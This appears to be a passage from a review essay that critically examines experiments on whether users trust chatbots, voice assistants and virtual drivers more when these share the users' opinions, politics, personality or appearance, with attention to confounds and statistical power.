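Another possible explanation, not discussed in the paper, is regression to the mean. Some people who score high on a questionnaire do so partly by chance, and tend to score closer to the middle the second time even if nothing happens in between. This shift would look like persuasion when the chatbot disagrees with them, because it moves their scores towards the chatbot's position, and it would hide persuasion when the chatbot agrees. A group that answered the questions twice without a conversation would show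 how large the shift is, but everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot.

Participants who began exactly neutral give the most reliable evidence of the chatbots' effect, because they had no reason to drift either way. The regression estimates that they moved about 0.2 points towards the chatbot's side. So the chatbots did change people's opinions, but it's less clear that disagreeing made them more persuasive. Either way, ratings of persuasiveness are a poor substitute for measuring opinions before and after. A designer who relied on the ratings would choose the agreeing chatbot to persuade people, even though the people who rate it highest already agree with it.

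### Chatbots with a political side

Political opinions also signal group membership. Someone who learns that a chatbot opposes gun control may see it as sharing an opinion, belonging to a party, or both. Experimenters have dealt with this by hiding the chatbot's party, hinting at it, or announcing it.

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which University of Washington researchers instructed one version of ChatGPT to respond as a radical left Democrat, another as a radical right Republican and a third as a neutral citizen. They told all three not to mention these labels. In one task, the chatbot advised participants on how a city should split extra funding among public safety, veterans' services, schools and welfare. The university reports that Democrats and Republicans both leaned towards the bias of the chatbot they had used, so a difference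 in politics evidently didn't cancel the influence of the advice. But the experiment doesn't test how people respond to an agent they recognise as an opponent, because a Republican who hears a case for more school funding from an unlabelled chatbot may not think of it as coming from a Democrat.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, gave participants stronger hints about the chatbots' politics. They had 705 Americans check political news headlines with left- and right-leaning chatbots. In the first experiment, 412 people rated eight headlines from complete distrust to complete trust. They then checked four headlines with one chatbot and four with the other, and rated each headline again. The researchers didn't say that the chatbots were political, but they listed the outlets each one drew on, such as *The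 Guardian* and MSNBC for the left and Fox News and Breitbart for the right. Each chatbot opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and cited sources marked in blue or red. In the second experiment, 293 people chose which chatbot to use.

The chatbot raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones, largely regardless of whether it shared the user's politics. Its politics mattered only when a true headline was politically distant from the user. In that case, a chatbot that was also distant from the user raised trust less, and a moderate one raised it more. People also updated their trust when the chatbot's verdict was wrong or inconclusive.

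This is closer to reliance than anything Eder and colleagues measured, because people revised a judgement in response to advice. Similarity also played a much weaker role. One reason may be that people could judge the chatbots by their verdicts, explanations and links as well as their politics. Another is that participants rated the chatbots' politics after using them, at least in the first experiment, so a chatbot that debunked a headline someone liked may have seemed more like an opponent. That would make comparisons based on perceived politics less reliable. For calibrated trust, the errors matter more than the politics, because a person who follows a wrong verdict from either side is relying on the agent too much.

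People could still prefer to consult an agent that shares their politics, even if agents from either side would sway them. He and colleagues mention preliminary work in which Republicans on the social network X tended to choose Grok, which its developers configured to be "not woke", over the more neutral Perplexity. If that is typical, politics may have more effect on which chatbot's errors people see than on whether they believe them.

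### Calling the same chatbot an opponent

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) varied only what people heard about the chatbot. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of that view.

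Beforehand, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI models can have biases and that AI companies try to correct them, but not which way the biases lean. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Half of this group also read about the possible political affiliations of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him beside Donald Trump (for Democrats) or Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans).

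In the blank-screen group, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 with the strong warning, which is 28% less, and by 0.93 with the milder one. The share who abandoned the view entirely dropped from 34% to 22%. Both warnings also reduced the change in opinion more than the warning about bias in general did, so people were reacting to which party the bias favoured as well as to the idea of bias.

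ChatGPT still had nearly three quarters of its usual effect on people who had just heard that it was biased against them. Similarity may still matter, because no group heard that ChatGPT favoured their own party. The experiment therefore measured how much an outgroup label reduced the effect, but not how much an ingroup label might increase it.

The warning reduced people's general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations, while it reduced the change in their economic views by about 0.24. A researcher who had measured only trust might have concluded that the warning had little effect. People who read the strong warning also wrote more in the conversation and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as partisans defending their side, but people of any party have good reason to examine a source's arguments more carefully after hearing that its data is skewed.

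### Separating party from opinion

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans chose a political issue they cared about and wrote down their position. They then talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot for up to four exchanges. The study independently varied whether the chatbot presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and whether it agreed or disagreed with their position.

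Participants rated, on five-point scales, their satisfaction with the conversation and their willingness to discuss politics again with the group the chatbot represented. The chatbot that shared both the participant's party and opinion scored highest on both measures, and the table shows how the others differed from it.

| Chatbot | Satisfaction | Willingness to talk with its group again |
|---|---|---|
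| Own party, agrees | baseline | baseline |
| Own party, disagrees | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −0.71 | −0.82 |

Satisfaction depended much more on agreement than on party. People enjoyed talking to a chatbot from the opposing party that agreed with them more than to one from their own party that didn't. When the chatbot disagreed, sharing the user's party didn't raise satisfaction. Willingness to talk again followed party more than opinion, which makes sense because the question was about the group. A single score for how people responded to the chatbot would have mixed these two results.

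The chatbot's party label also affected how people felt about real parties. Talking to an agreeing chatbot from the other party made them about 4 points warmer towards that party, on a 100-point scale, than talking to one that shared their party and opinion. A disagreeing chatbot from their own party made them about 2 points cooler towards that party. Most of these effects had disappeared in a follow-up survey at least a month later. The effects suggest that people took the label fairly seriously, even though they knew they were talking to an AI and only 1,456 of the 1,983 correctly identified what the researchers had told the chatbot to be.

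Unlike Eder and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found no meaningful change in people's own positions. The topics may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues' participants had picked an issue that mattered to them and committed themselves in writing, whereas Eder and colleagues deliberately used low-stakes topics. The size of the persuasive effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where the chatbot was instructed only to change people's minds, suggests that instructions matter as well.

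None of these political experiments establishes that a chatbot should take its user's side to be trusted. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models, and more users trusted a more neutral stance. This finding is useful to a company with customers in both parties, but it doesn't show whether any one user prefers neutrality to agreement, because a stance can win more users overall by annoying fewer of them. Byrne and Rosenbaum differed on this question. Rosenbaum thought that only disagreement has an effect.

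Politics may also influence the people who train the models. Treiman, Ho and Kool argue in the preprint *Partisan by proxy* (2026) that favouritism towards one's own group biases how people train AI as well as how they interact with it. If so, an agent's political match with its users could depend partly on who gave it feedback, and researchers studying the effects of that match would also have to ask where it came from.

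### Is agreement similarity or evidence?

A chatbot's agreement gives users information about how good it is, as well as how similar it is to them, so even a user who doesn't care about similarity should trust an agreeing chatbot more. The discussion so far has covered only similarity.

Suppose that a traveller is 80% sure that a hotel is within walking distance of the station. The travel assistant is either good, and right 90% of the time on such questions, or poor, and right 60% of the time. The traveller thinks the two equally likely. A good assistant will agree with the traveller with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, counting the cases where both are right and those where both are wrong. For a poor one the figure is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If the assistant agrees, the chance that it is a good one rises from 50% to

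0.74 / (0.74 + 0.56) ≈ 57%

If it disagrees, the chance falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.44) ≈ 37%.

The traveller now trusts the assistant more without liking it any better. Disagreement also lowered the traveller's trust by 13 percentage points, while agreement raised it by only 7, because a confident person expects agreement and so learns more from disagreement. Rosenbaum's pattern, in which disagreement has most of the effect, can therefore come from ordinary reasoning about evidence, even if people don't assume that strangers are like them.

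The evidence account makes some predictions of its own. A traveller who has no idea whether the hotel is close should learn nothing about the assistant from its answer, because good and poor assistants are equally likely to agree with a blind guess. Once a traveller has noticed that an assistant agrees with everything, they should learn nothing from its agreement either.

We can't yet tell from the results which account is right. If agreement were only evidence, it should raise perceived competence much more than perceived warmth. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, it raised both by about the same amount, but a good impression of the chatbot on either trait could have raised its rating on the other. Participants also thought a chatbot that shared their opinion was more similar to them in how it thought. Eder and colleagues don't report whether this perceived similarity accounts for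 the extra trust. Even if it did, people who think well of their own opinions could mean "it's sensible" when they say "it thinks like me".

Kim and colleagues' results tend to support similarity–attraction, at least for satisfaction. Participants were less satisfied with a chatbot that agreed with them when it was a political opponent than when it was a fellow partisan. Someone looking for evidence should value the opponent's agreement more, because a fellow partisan would probably have agreed anyway. But satisfaction doesn't show whether participants thought a chatbot was right, and they might have enjoyed one chatbot more while learning more from the other.

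DiGiuseppe and Robison gave the chatbot the same instructions and the same view to defend in every group, but their warning combined two reasons for doubt. It put ChatGPT on the other side and described its training data as skewed, which is a reason to doubt its accuracy. The study by He and colleagues used headlines that really were true or false, as a test of evidence requires, but participants rated them without an established record of how often each chatbot had been right.

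Even on matters of taste, such as whether the beach is better than the mountains, shared opinions can give people a good reason to trust an agent. A travel assistant that shares its user's taste in hotels will probably choose better hotels for that user, so trusting it more is good judgement. Telling people that a coin toss decided a chatbot's opinions would remove that reason for trust, but it might also remove the similarity, since opinions chosen that way hardly seem to belong to the chatbot.

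A better design would vary the agent's demonstrated accuracy separately from whether it agrees with participants. Participants would first see that the agent had done either well or badly on a task with known answers, such as estimating hotel prices. The agent would then agree with them, disagree, or give no opinion on an unrelated question such as animal research. Finally, it would advise them on more price estimates, and the experimenter would record the weight of advice and ratings of liking and trust.

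If agreement works only as evidence of accuracy, it should have little effect on the weight of advice once people know the agent's record. If it works as similarity, people should give more weight to the agreeing agent than to a disagreeing one with the same record, and perhaps even when the agreeing agent's record is bad. Comparing both agents with the one that gives no opinion would show whether agreement attracts people or disagreement repels them. Using a separate task for the advice also avoids the problem that like-minded agents pose for the agreement fraction.

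None of these experiments has that design. It needs more people than any of them used, because testing whether a good record shrinks the effect of agreement means comparing four averages instead of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations in that effect, an experiment would need nearly 800 people in each of the six groups, or about 4,700 in all. That is more than twice as many as DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited.

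## Agents that share the user's personality

People may trust an agent that agrees with them because it seems well informed. This explanation applies much less to a shared personality, because a lively user can infer almost nothing about a chatbot's accuracy from its liveliness. If people trust agents whose personalities resemble their own, similarity itself is the more likely reason.

The effect of similar personality is harder to isolate than the effect of similar opinions, because most people prefer the same traits. Singh and colleagues could avoid popular opinions by choosing issues on which students were evenly split, but most people would rather deal with someone kind and calm than with someone rude and nervous, whatever they are like themselves. Most people also describe themselves as kind and fairly calm, so an agent that resembles a typical user will also be pleasant. If people like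 the agent, an experimenter can't immediately tell whether they like the resemblance or the kindness.

Psychologists usually describe personality with five traits, known as the Big Five: openness (curiosity and creativity), conscientiousness (organisation and diligence), extroversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (cooperation and warmth) and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and distress). Some researchers score neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability. Questionnaires typically give a person a score from 1 to 5 on each trait. Designers give an agent a trait by copying the habits of people who have it. For example, extroverts tend to write more than introverts, in simpler sentences and with more cheerful emojis. *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use* (Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot designed to write this way.

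### Dominant computers and extroverted voices

In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) gave computers a personality by changing only their style of speaking and the order of turns. They used a standard test to class 48 people as dominant or submissive, and randomly paired each person with a dominant or a submissive computer. Each pair worked on a well-known exercise about surviving in the desert. The dominant computer made assertions, gave commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive one asked questions, made suggestions, expressed little confidence and went second. Both gave the same information from a fixed script.

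People whose computer had a personality like theirs rated it as warmer and more competent, found the session more satisfying, and thought better of their own performance. Converting the test statistics gives a *d* of about 0.6 for warmth, 0.7 for satisfaction, 0.9 for their own performance and 1.0 for competence. As in the politeness experiment, these figures are probably too high, because with 24 matched and 24 mismatched participants, only a measured *d* above about 0.6 is significant.

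The result is hard to reconcile with complementarity, which makes its firmest prediction about dominance. Nass and colleagues took their description of dominance from a 1983 paper by the psychologist Donald Kiesler on this kind of complementarity, but found the opposite of what complementarity predicts. All their measures were questionnaires, though, so they learned how competent people thought the computer was but not whether anyone took its suggestions.

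Nass and Lee (2001) extended the idea to synthetic speech, where cues such as speed and pitch can suggest extroversion. Völkel and colleagues report that extroverted users of a book-buying website preferred the extroverted voice. Rahman and Desai add that the effect was weaker with text, which suggests that users must notice a personality before they can respond to it.

Isbister and Nass (2000) found that users tended to favour characters with complementary rather than similar personalities. They also found that people preferred characters with consistent personality cues, a preference that is separate from matching but could easily distort a test of it. If a designer writes a convincing extrovert and an unconvincing introvert, the extrovert will do better with everyone, and perhaps best with the extroverts who recognise it.

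### User, agent or match

Three effects can look like similarity–attraction. Some users may like all agents more than other users do, everyone may like some agents more than others, and particular users and agents may suit each other.

Suppose that extroverts rate a lively agent 4 and a quiet one 3, while introverts rate the lively agent 3 and the quiet one 2. Matched pairs (extroverts with the lively agent, introverts with the quiet one) and mismatched pairs both average 3, so matching makes no difference. But a researcher who recruited only extroverts would see them rate the lively agent higher, and might conclude that people prefer agents similar to themselves.

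Völkel and colleagues cite work in which users preferred different levels of extroversion in a robot depending on how extroverted they were themselves. The larger body of evidence concerns the effect of users' own personality, whether or not it matches the robot's. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Zangari and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which Esterwood and colleagues (2021) analysed 26 studies and found that people's personality is related to how readily they accept robots. This correlation doesn't show that people prefer robots like themselves, because extroverts who accept quiet and lively robots alike would also contribute to it.

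### A chatbot that mirrors its user

Language models let researchers give an agent a whole personality, even that of a particular person. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments, reported in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*. Participants chatted in writing with two versions of a GPT-4 model, called Pat and Alex, in random order. They knew that both were AI, but the researchers also told them that the aim was to find out whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person. This invites people to answer socially, so the experiments are a weak test of whether people would respond socially to an AI unprompted.

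Afterwards, participants rated each chatbot from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) on six statements:

- "I felt that we are similar"
- "I enjoyed our conversation"
- "I would chat with them again"
- "I felt that they were different from me" (reversed)
- "I felt distant from them" (reversed)
- "I felt that they understood me"

Castiello and colleagues call the average of the six "affiliation." None of the statements is about trust, and participants never had to act on anything the chatbot told them.

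In the experiment on anxiety (89 people analysed), one chatbot had instructions to talk like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. The anxious chatbot used words such as "worry" and "nervous", and the calm one used words such as "awesome". People generally felt closer to the calm chatbot, which scored 0.61 against −0.20 for the anxious one. But the more anxious participants were, the closer they felt to the anxious chatbot (a correlation of 0.30), while their anxiety hardly affected how close they felt to the calm one. The correlation between a participant's anxiety and the gap between their two ratings was 0.22 as printed, though the *p*-value and effect size beside it both fit about 0.27. The calm chatbot's large lead therefore shrank as participants' anxiety rose, but this doesn't mean that anxious people preferred the anxious chatbot.

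The experiment on extroversion (97 people analysed) had a similar result. More extroverted participants felt closer to the extroverted chatbot (a correlation of 0.28), but extroversion had no relation to how close participants felt to the introverted one (0.02). If similarity attracted introverts as much as extroverts, introverts should have felt closer to the introverted chatbot than extroverts did. Castiello and colleagues suggest that calmness and introversion are hard to convey in a short written conversation.

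Both experiments are a fair test of match, because all the participants rated the same two chatbots and only the participants' own traits differed. The pattern can't arise just because one chatbot is nicer to everyone. However, some of the six statements that measure affiliation are about similarity itself. On anxiety, the effect came mainly from feeling that the chatbot was similar and understanding, and not different or distant. On extroversion, it came from the statements about similarity and difference. Participants may therefore have noticed the resemblance without liking the chatbot more for it. If a match moved the ratings of "similar" and "different" one point each toward similarity and left the other four unchanged, affiliation would still rise by a third of a point.

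Answers to the scale's six statements tended to rise and fall together, and the total correlated at 0.89 with an established questionnaire on how connected people feel in conversation, so affiliation is more than recognition. But it is at best a measure of liking that includes the idea of similarity, and researchers testing whether similarity causes liking would do better to measure the two separately.

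Castiello and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment on whole personalities. They had 100 people answer a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, then gave GPT-4.1 two sets of instructions for each person, one describing the person's own profile and the other its exact opposite. They scored each trait from −2 to 2 and reversed the sign to get the opposite. A participant who scored 2 on openness and 0 on extroversion would meet an inverted chatbot with −2 on openness and 0 on extroversion.

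After 24 turns with each chatbot, participants on average felt closer to the one that mirrored their personality than to the one that inverted it (*d* = 0.57), and 64% felt closer to the mirroring one. The effect was stronger for participants with more extreme personalities, whose two chatbots differed more.

### The opposite of an agreeable person

The experiment has a serious confound, because the opposite of a typical participant's personality is one that few people would choose as company. Rahman and Desai recruited 150 Americans from the same online platform, and their answers are a reasonable guide to how such samples describe themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 4.08 for openness, 4.02 for agreeableness, 3.73 for conscientiousness, 2.63 for extroversion and, with emotional stability reversed, 2.52 for neuroticism. Inverting these scores around the midpoint gives 1.92,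 1.98, 2.27, 3.37 and 3.48, which describes someone incurious, unkind, careless and rather anxious, though slightly more outgoing than the average participant.

The chatbots' messages fit this description. Castiello and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4 sort the messages by tone, and the mirroring chatbot wrote more positive ones (*d* = 1.0) and fewer negative ones (*d* = 0.74). These differences are larger than the difference in affiliation that they might explain. Participants also wrote more positively to the mirroring chatbot, which the researchers treat as another sign of affiliation. But in the anxiety experiment, participants wrote more positively to the calm chatbot regardless of how anxious they were, so they may just have been copying the chatbot's tone.

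A little algebra shows which participants could settle the matter. Let *m* be a participant's agreeableness, from −2 to 2. The mirror's agreeableness is then *m* and the inverted chatbot's is −*m*. If everyone simply likes agreeable chatbots, and each unit of agreeableness adds *L* points of affiliation, then

mirror − inverse = *Lm* − *L*(−*m*) = 2*Lm*

If people care only about similarity, and each unit of distance costs *S* points, then

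mirror − inverse = 0 − (−*S* × 2|*m*|) = 2*S*|*m*|

Both formulas predict that an agreeable participant with *m* = 1 will prefer the mirror. Their predictions differ only for disagreeable participants. One with *m* = −1 should prefer the inverted chatbot by 2*L* points if people like kindness, and the mirror by 2*S* points if they like resemblance. The two explanations therefore make almost the same predictions in a sample where nearly everyone is agreeable.

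Castiello and colleagues also tested which traits predicted preferring an AI that mirrored the user's personality to one with the opposite personality. Agreeableness was the clearest predictor, and extroversion also predicted the preference once they dropped the traits that added little to the model. They took this to suggest that agreeable and extroverted people are more likely to feel close to an AI that mirrors them. The simpler explanation is that people preferred the friendlier AI, which was the mirror for agreeable people and the opposite for disagreeable people.

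Neurotic participants, however, tended to prefer the chatbot that mirrored their personality, although the trend was not statistically significant. If people simply liked calm chatbots, these participants should have preferred the inverted one, which was calm. Their preference fits the result of the anxiety experiment and suggests that similarity partly explains which chatbots people like.

Other experiments have included the same confound on purpose. In *Building Rapport with Extraverted and Introverted Agents*, the researchers wrote more positive dialogue for the extroverted agent because positivity is part of extroversion. A preference for that agent could therefore be a preference for positive dialogue.

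The likeable end of a trait can matter, as with agreeableness. Völkel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Völkel and Kaya in which agreeable users preferred a highly agreeable chatbot, but disagreeable users showed no preference for a disagreeable one. Rahman and Desai note that most users liked the disagreeable chatbots less, regardless of the users' own agreeableness.

Experimenters could remove the confound by having each participant talk to two chatbots, one that copies the participant's personality and one that copies a randomly chosen stranger's. Every personality would then appear once with its owner and once with someone else, so the two conditions would be equally kind, calm and cheerful on average. Any remaining preference for the chatbot that copies the participant would come from the match. The effect would almost certainly be smaller than 0.57, partly because strangers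 resemble a participant more than the participant's exact opposite does. The experiment would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

### A middling personality and a good match

Rahman and Desai varied how strongly an assistant expressed personality instead of using inverted personalities. They had 150 adults plan a one-day summer trip to New York with a GPT-4o assistant, which helped them choose a neighbourhood, a place to rest, activities and transport, and then produced an itinerary. A third of the participants had an assistant set low on all of the Big Five traits, a third had one set to medium, and a third had one set high. Neuroticism was reversed, so low meant anxious.

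Participants preferred the medium assistant. It scored significantly higher than the low one on perceived intelligence, enjoyment, humanlikeness, intention to use, stated trust and likeability. It also scored higher than the high one on intelligence and likeability, but its lead on trust was not significant. Some participants found the low assistant flat, and one compared the high assistant's personality to "a teenage cheerleader". The task may matter, because someone with ten minutes to plan a trip could find a bubbly assistant more tiresome than someone who just wants to chat would.

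The researchers also combined all five traits into a single match score. They squared the difference between the participant's and the assistant's scores on each trait, added the squares and took the square root. They divided this distance by √80, the largest possible, and subtracted the result from 1, so that a perfect match scores 1 and a complete mismatch 0. The match score correlated with stated trust at 0.29 and with likeability at 0.30.

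The problem is that the medium assistant is also the best match for most people. If the assistants score 1, 3 and 5 on every trait, a participant who scores 3.5 on every trait is √(5 × 2.5²) ≈ 5.6 from the low one, √(5 × 0.5²) ≈ 1.1 from the medium one, and √(5 × 1.5²) ≈ 3.4 from the high one. The table lists the resulting match scores alongside Rahman and Desai's findings for each group.

| Assistant | Distance for a user at 3.5 on every trait | That user's match score | Median match score in the group | Average stated trust (out of 7) |
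|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1) | 5.6 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 5.30 |
| Medium (3) | 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 5.79 |
| High (5) | 3.4 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 5.52 |

The three groups rank in the same order on trust as on match, so the two would correlate even if participants didn't care about match and simply found the medium assistant the most sensible. Rahman and Desai also sorted participants into three clusters by how their traits differed from their assistant's, but the clusters largely reproduced the three groups. The well-matched cluster came mostly from the medium group (77%), the cluster with a large mismatch on extroversion came mostly from the high group (92%), and the cluster that matched on no trait came almost entirely from the low group (98%).

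The scores of 1, 3 and 5 are also approximations. They are the ones GPT-4o gave most often when it answered a personality questionnaire under each set of instructions, and the researchers accepted anything above 3.67 as high. If the high assistant had scored 4 on every trait, it would have been as close to our participant as the medium one, at a distance of 1.1. More importantly, a model's questionnaire answers may not reflect how it comes across while discussing hotels, and participants never rated the assistant's personality.

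Rahman and Desai control for each person's group, which is the right way to separate match from medium expression. Most of the match effect then disappears. Match explains an additional 2.5% of the variation in trust (*p* = 0.049) and smaller, non-significant shares of the variation in the other outcomes. The test of the coefficient for trust gives *p* = 0.084. These two tests normally agree when a researcher adds a single variable, so the calculations must have differed, and the evidence is borderline by either test. With six independent outcomes, chance alone would produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 about 26% of the time. The estimates all point in the expected direction, though, and a larger study might find a modest effect.

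Even within a group, match can be confounded with generosity in rating. Among participants given the high assistant, the best matched are those who score high on every trait. These agreeable, open, calm people may give generous ratings to any assistant. Rahman and Desai report a correlation between match and trust (0.41) in a cluster drawn mostly from this group. It would be better evidence if anxious, disagreeable participants trusted the low assistant more than others did, because generosity couldn't explain that.

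The participants' comments are no clearer. The researchers cite one participant's remark that the assistant's personality "meshed with mine" as a sign that fit matters. But that person had the medium assistant and a match score of 0.648, below the median for that group.

### Experiments that found no benefit

Several experiments have found no benefit from matching. Spagnolli and colleagues matched the Big Five profile of a text-based health assistant to the user's and found no significant advantage, according to Rahman and Desai.

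In the longest trial, Völkel and colleagues had 34 people use three stress-tracking chatbots on Telegram, one extroverted, one average and one introverted, for four days each. The chatbots asked about stressful events each day and finished with a report. Users' own traits had no significant effect on which chatbot they wanted to use again, and 21 of the 34 ranked the extroverted one first.

The null result has two weaknesses. With 34 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.46 or more, which is larger than the correlations Castiello and colleagues found. Users also didn't see the introverted chatbot as introverted, so the study couldn't test whether introverted users prefer an introverted partner. They scored it 3.32 out of 5 for extroversion, slightly above the average of 3.23 for people and almost the same as the average chatbot's 3.41.

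Völkel and colleagues also counted how much people wrote. Participants used about 36 words to describe each stressful event to the average chatbot and about 16 more to the introverted one. They used about 9 more words with the extroverted chatbot than with the average one, but that difference was not statistically significant. So people didn't write the most to the chatbot they liked best. The researchers interpret word count as engagement, but some participants found the introverted chatbot complicated or hard to react to, and people may write longer answers to questions they find difficult.

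Studies of voices have found null results too. In *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier synthetic voices, made by adjusting settings, were caricatures. They instead cloned the voices of real people, using one very extroverted and one very introverted speaker of each sex. After listening to a five-minute passage about job burnout, 146 students rated the voice. They liked the extroverted woman's voice more than the introverted woman's, and rated the two men about the same. The listeners' own extroversion was not significantly related to how much they liked the voice (a correlation of 0.12).

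The overall correlation can't show whether people prefer voices that match their own personality. If they do, extroverts should rate extroverted voices higher and introverted voices lower, and the two trends would cancel out. The relevant test covers only the 78 people who first heard an extroverted voice, and there was no significant correlation among them either. But a sample of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.31 or larger, so the result is compatible with the 0.28 that Castiello and colleagues found for extroverts and an extroverted chatbot.

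Listeners also have to be able to hear the trait. In a companion study of 388 people, Hackney, Zangari and colleagues found that listeners could tell the extroverted woman's voice from the introverted woman's but could not reliably do so for the men, even though the two men had the lowest and highest possible scores on a seven-point scale and the more introverted woman scored 2.35. A person's questionnaire score is evidently a poor guide to how extroverted they sound. Each type of voice came from only one person, so listeners may have liked one woman's accent or manner rather than her extroversion.

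Maxim and colleagues (2023) matched the extroversion in a virtual human's voice to that of the user in a mental health programme. Hackney, Zangari and colleagues report that matching did not make users like the agent more or make the programme more effective. Users' ratings depended mainly on their own extroversion. Users also generally preferred introverted agents, according to Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, who suggest that people may want to control the conversation when the subject is sensitive. Most users of the stress-tracking chatbots wanted the opposite, so which personality is more popular also seems to vary with the setting.

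### Why the results differ

Studies tend to find that a personality match has an effect when users can easily notice the trait. In *Exploring the Influence of Perceived Extroversion in Embodied Virtual Agents*, Lithoxoidou, Stamos and colleagues (2025) conveyed extroversion through an on-screen character's facial expressions and posture. Their 382 participants recognised the trait and trusted the agent more when its extroversion was close to their own. According to Hackney, Zangari and colleagues, Braun and colleagues (2019) found that drivers liked and trusted an in-car voice assistant more when its personality matched theirs. But noticing the trait isn't enough. Eder and colleagues' users rated the extroverted version of a chatbot as clearly warmer, yet they gave slightly more trust to a chatbot whose extroversion differed from their own.

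The effect of similarity also depends on the trait, and is clearest for dominance and extroversion, which are more a matter of taste than kindness or diligence are. Rahman and Desai report that Amin Kuhail and colleagues tested extroversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness in an advice chatbot and found effects mainly for extroversion. This makes sense if a trait can be attractive either because it is good or because it is shared. Nearly everyone wants a conscientious adviser, so even careless users are unlikely to prefer a careless one. But some people find a lively partner tiring, so how lively users are themselves may affect which agent they prefer.

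Studies also differ in what they compare the matched agent with. Castiello and colleagues compared it with the user's exact opposite, the comparison most likely to show a large effect. A company deciding whether to personalise an assistant would want to compare the matched version with its usual one. None of these experiments compared a matched agent with an agent that had a medium personality like the one Rahman and Desai found most popular, and matching might have little or no advantage over that.

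The result can also depend on whether researchers measure liking or trust. In the experiment by Lithoxoidou and colleagues, a personality match raised trust but had no significant effect on likeability. Similarly, shared attitudes increased trust more than attraction among Singh and colleagues' students. However, Lithoxoidou and colleagues describe the extra trust as going to agents whom participants *perceived* as similar to themselves. Hackney, Zangari and colleagues found preliminary signs that listeners hear their own extroversion in an agent's voice, particularly the first one they encounter. As with shared values, the perceived similarity could therefore be partly a result of trust.

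Two experiments measured how people behave toward an agent whose personality matches theirs. Shumanov and Johnson found that customers engaged more with a shop's chatbot whose extroversion matched their own, and that this improved sales. Völkel and colleagues specify that the benefit applied to interactions that offered a social gain. Gnewuch and colleagues found that users disclosed more personal information to a chatbot that was about as dominant as they were. Buying costs money and disclosure carries a risk, so both are closer to reliance than a rating is. But neither has a right answer, so these results don't establish whether a matched personality makes people accept bad advice. To test that, an experimenter would have to give the same advice, some of it wrong, through a matched and a mismatched agent and record the weight of advice for each.

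## Agents that share the user's face, voice or background

Users need a few minutes of conversation to form an impression of an agent's personality, but they can see its face or hear its accent at once. Such cues could be useful for machines that people have to trust before using them, such as self-driving cars. Frank Verberne, Jaap Ham and Cees Midden, psychologists at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, tried to make drivers trust a car by giving its software some of each driver's characteristics.

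### A virtual driver called Bob

Verberne, Ham and Midden first studied shared goals. They asked people to rank energy efficiency, speed, comfort and safety by importance, then described an adaptive cruise control system to them. People trusted the system more when it shared their ranking than when it had the reverse ranking. The reversal has the same problem as the inverted personalities in the experiment by Castiello and colleagues. Drivers who ranked safety first could distrust a system that ranked it last even if they did not care about similarity.

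In a study with a better control for faces, researchers made a virtual model of each participant's head and blended it half and half with a standard head. Half the participants met an agent with their own blend, and the rest met one with another participant's blend. Similar and dissimilar agents should therefore be equally good-looking on average.

In 2015, Verberne and his colleagues combined three kinds of similarity in a driving simulator experiment with 111 people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Similarity to Human Drivers Inspires Trust in Self-Driving Cars*, half of the participants met a virtual driver, Bob, whose face was an equal mix of their own photograph and a default male face. He also moved his head as they did and shared their driving goals. The other half met a Bob with none of these adaptations.

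Participants played a trust game with an agent named Bob, in which the credits they sent him were tripled. They also planned routes with his help, let him take the wheel, and reported whether they trusted him to drive. They trusted Bob more as a driver when he was similar to them, both before and after they had experience with him, but they did not send him significantly more credits. One session can't show whether the difference in trust fades with longer experience.

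With about 55 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.53 or more, so it could have missed a modest effect on the credits. Shared goals could also explain the whole pattern, even if the face and head movements had no effect. Passengers have good reason to prefer a driver with their own priorities, just as travellers do to prefer an assistant with their taste in hotels, but Bob's views on speed and comfort don't indicate how he will divide money.

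The experiment can't confirm this, because it varied the face, the movements and the goals together. To separate their effects fully, the researchers would have needed eight versions of Bob, one for every combination. The blended face may also have looked more humanlike than the default because it included a photograph of a real person.

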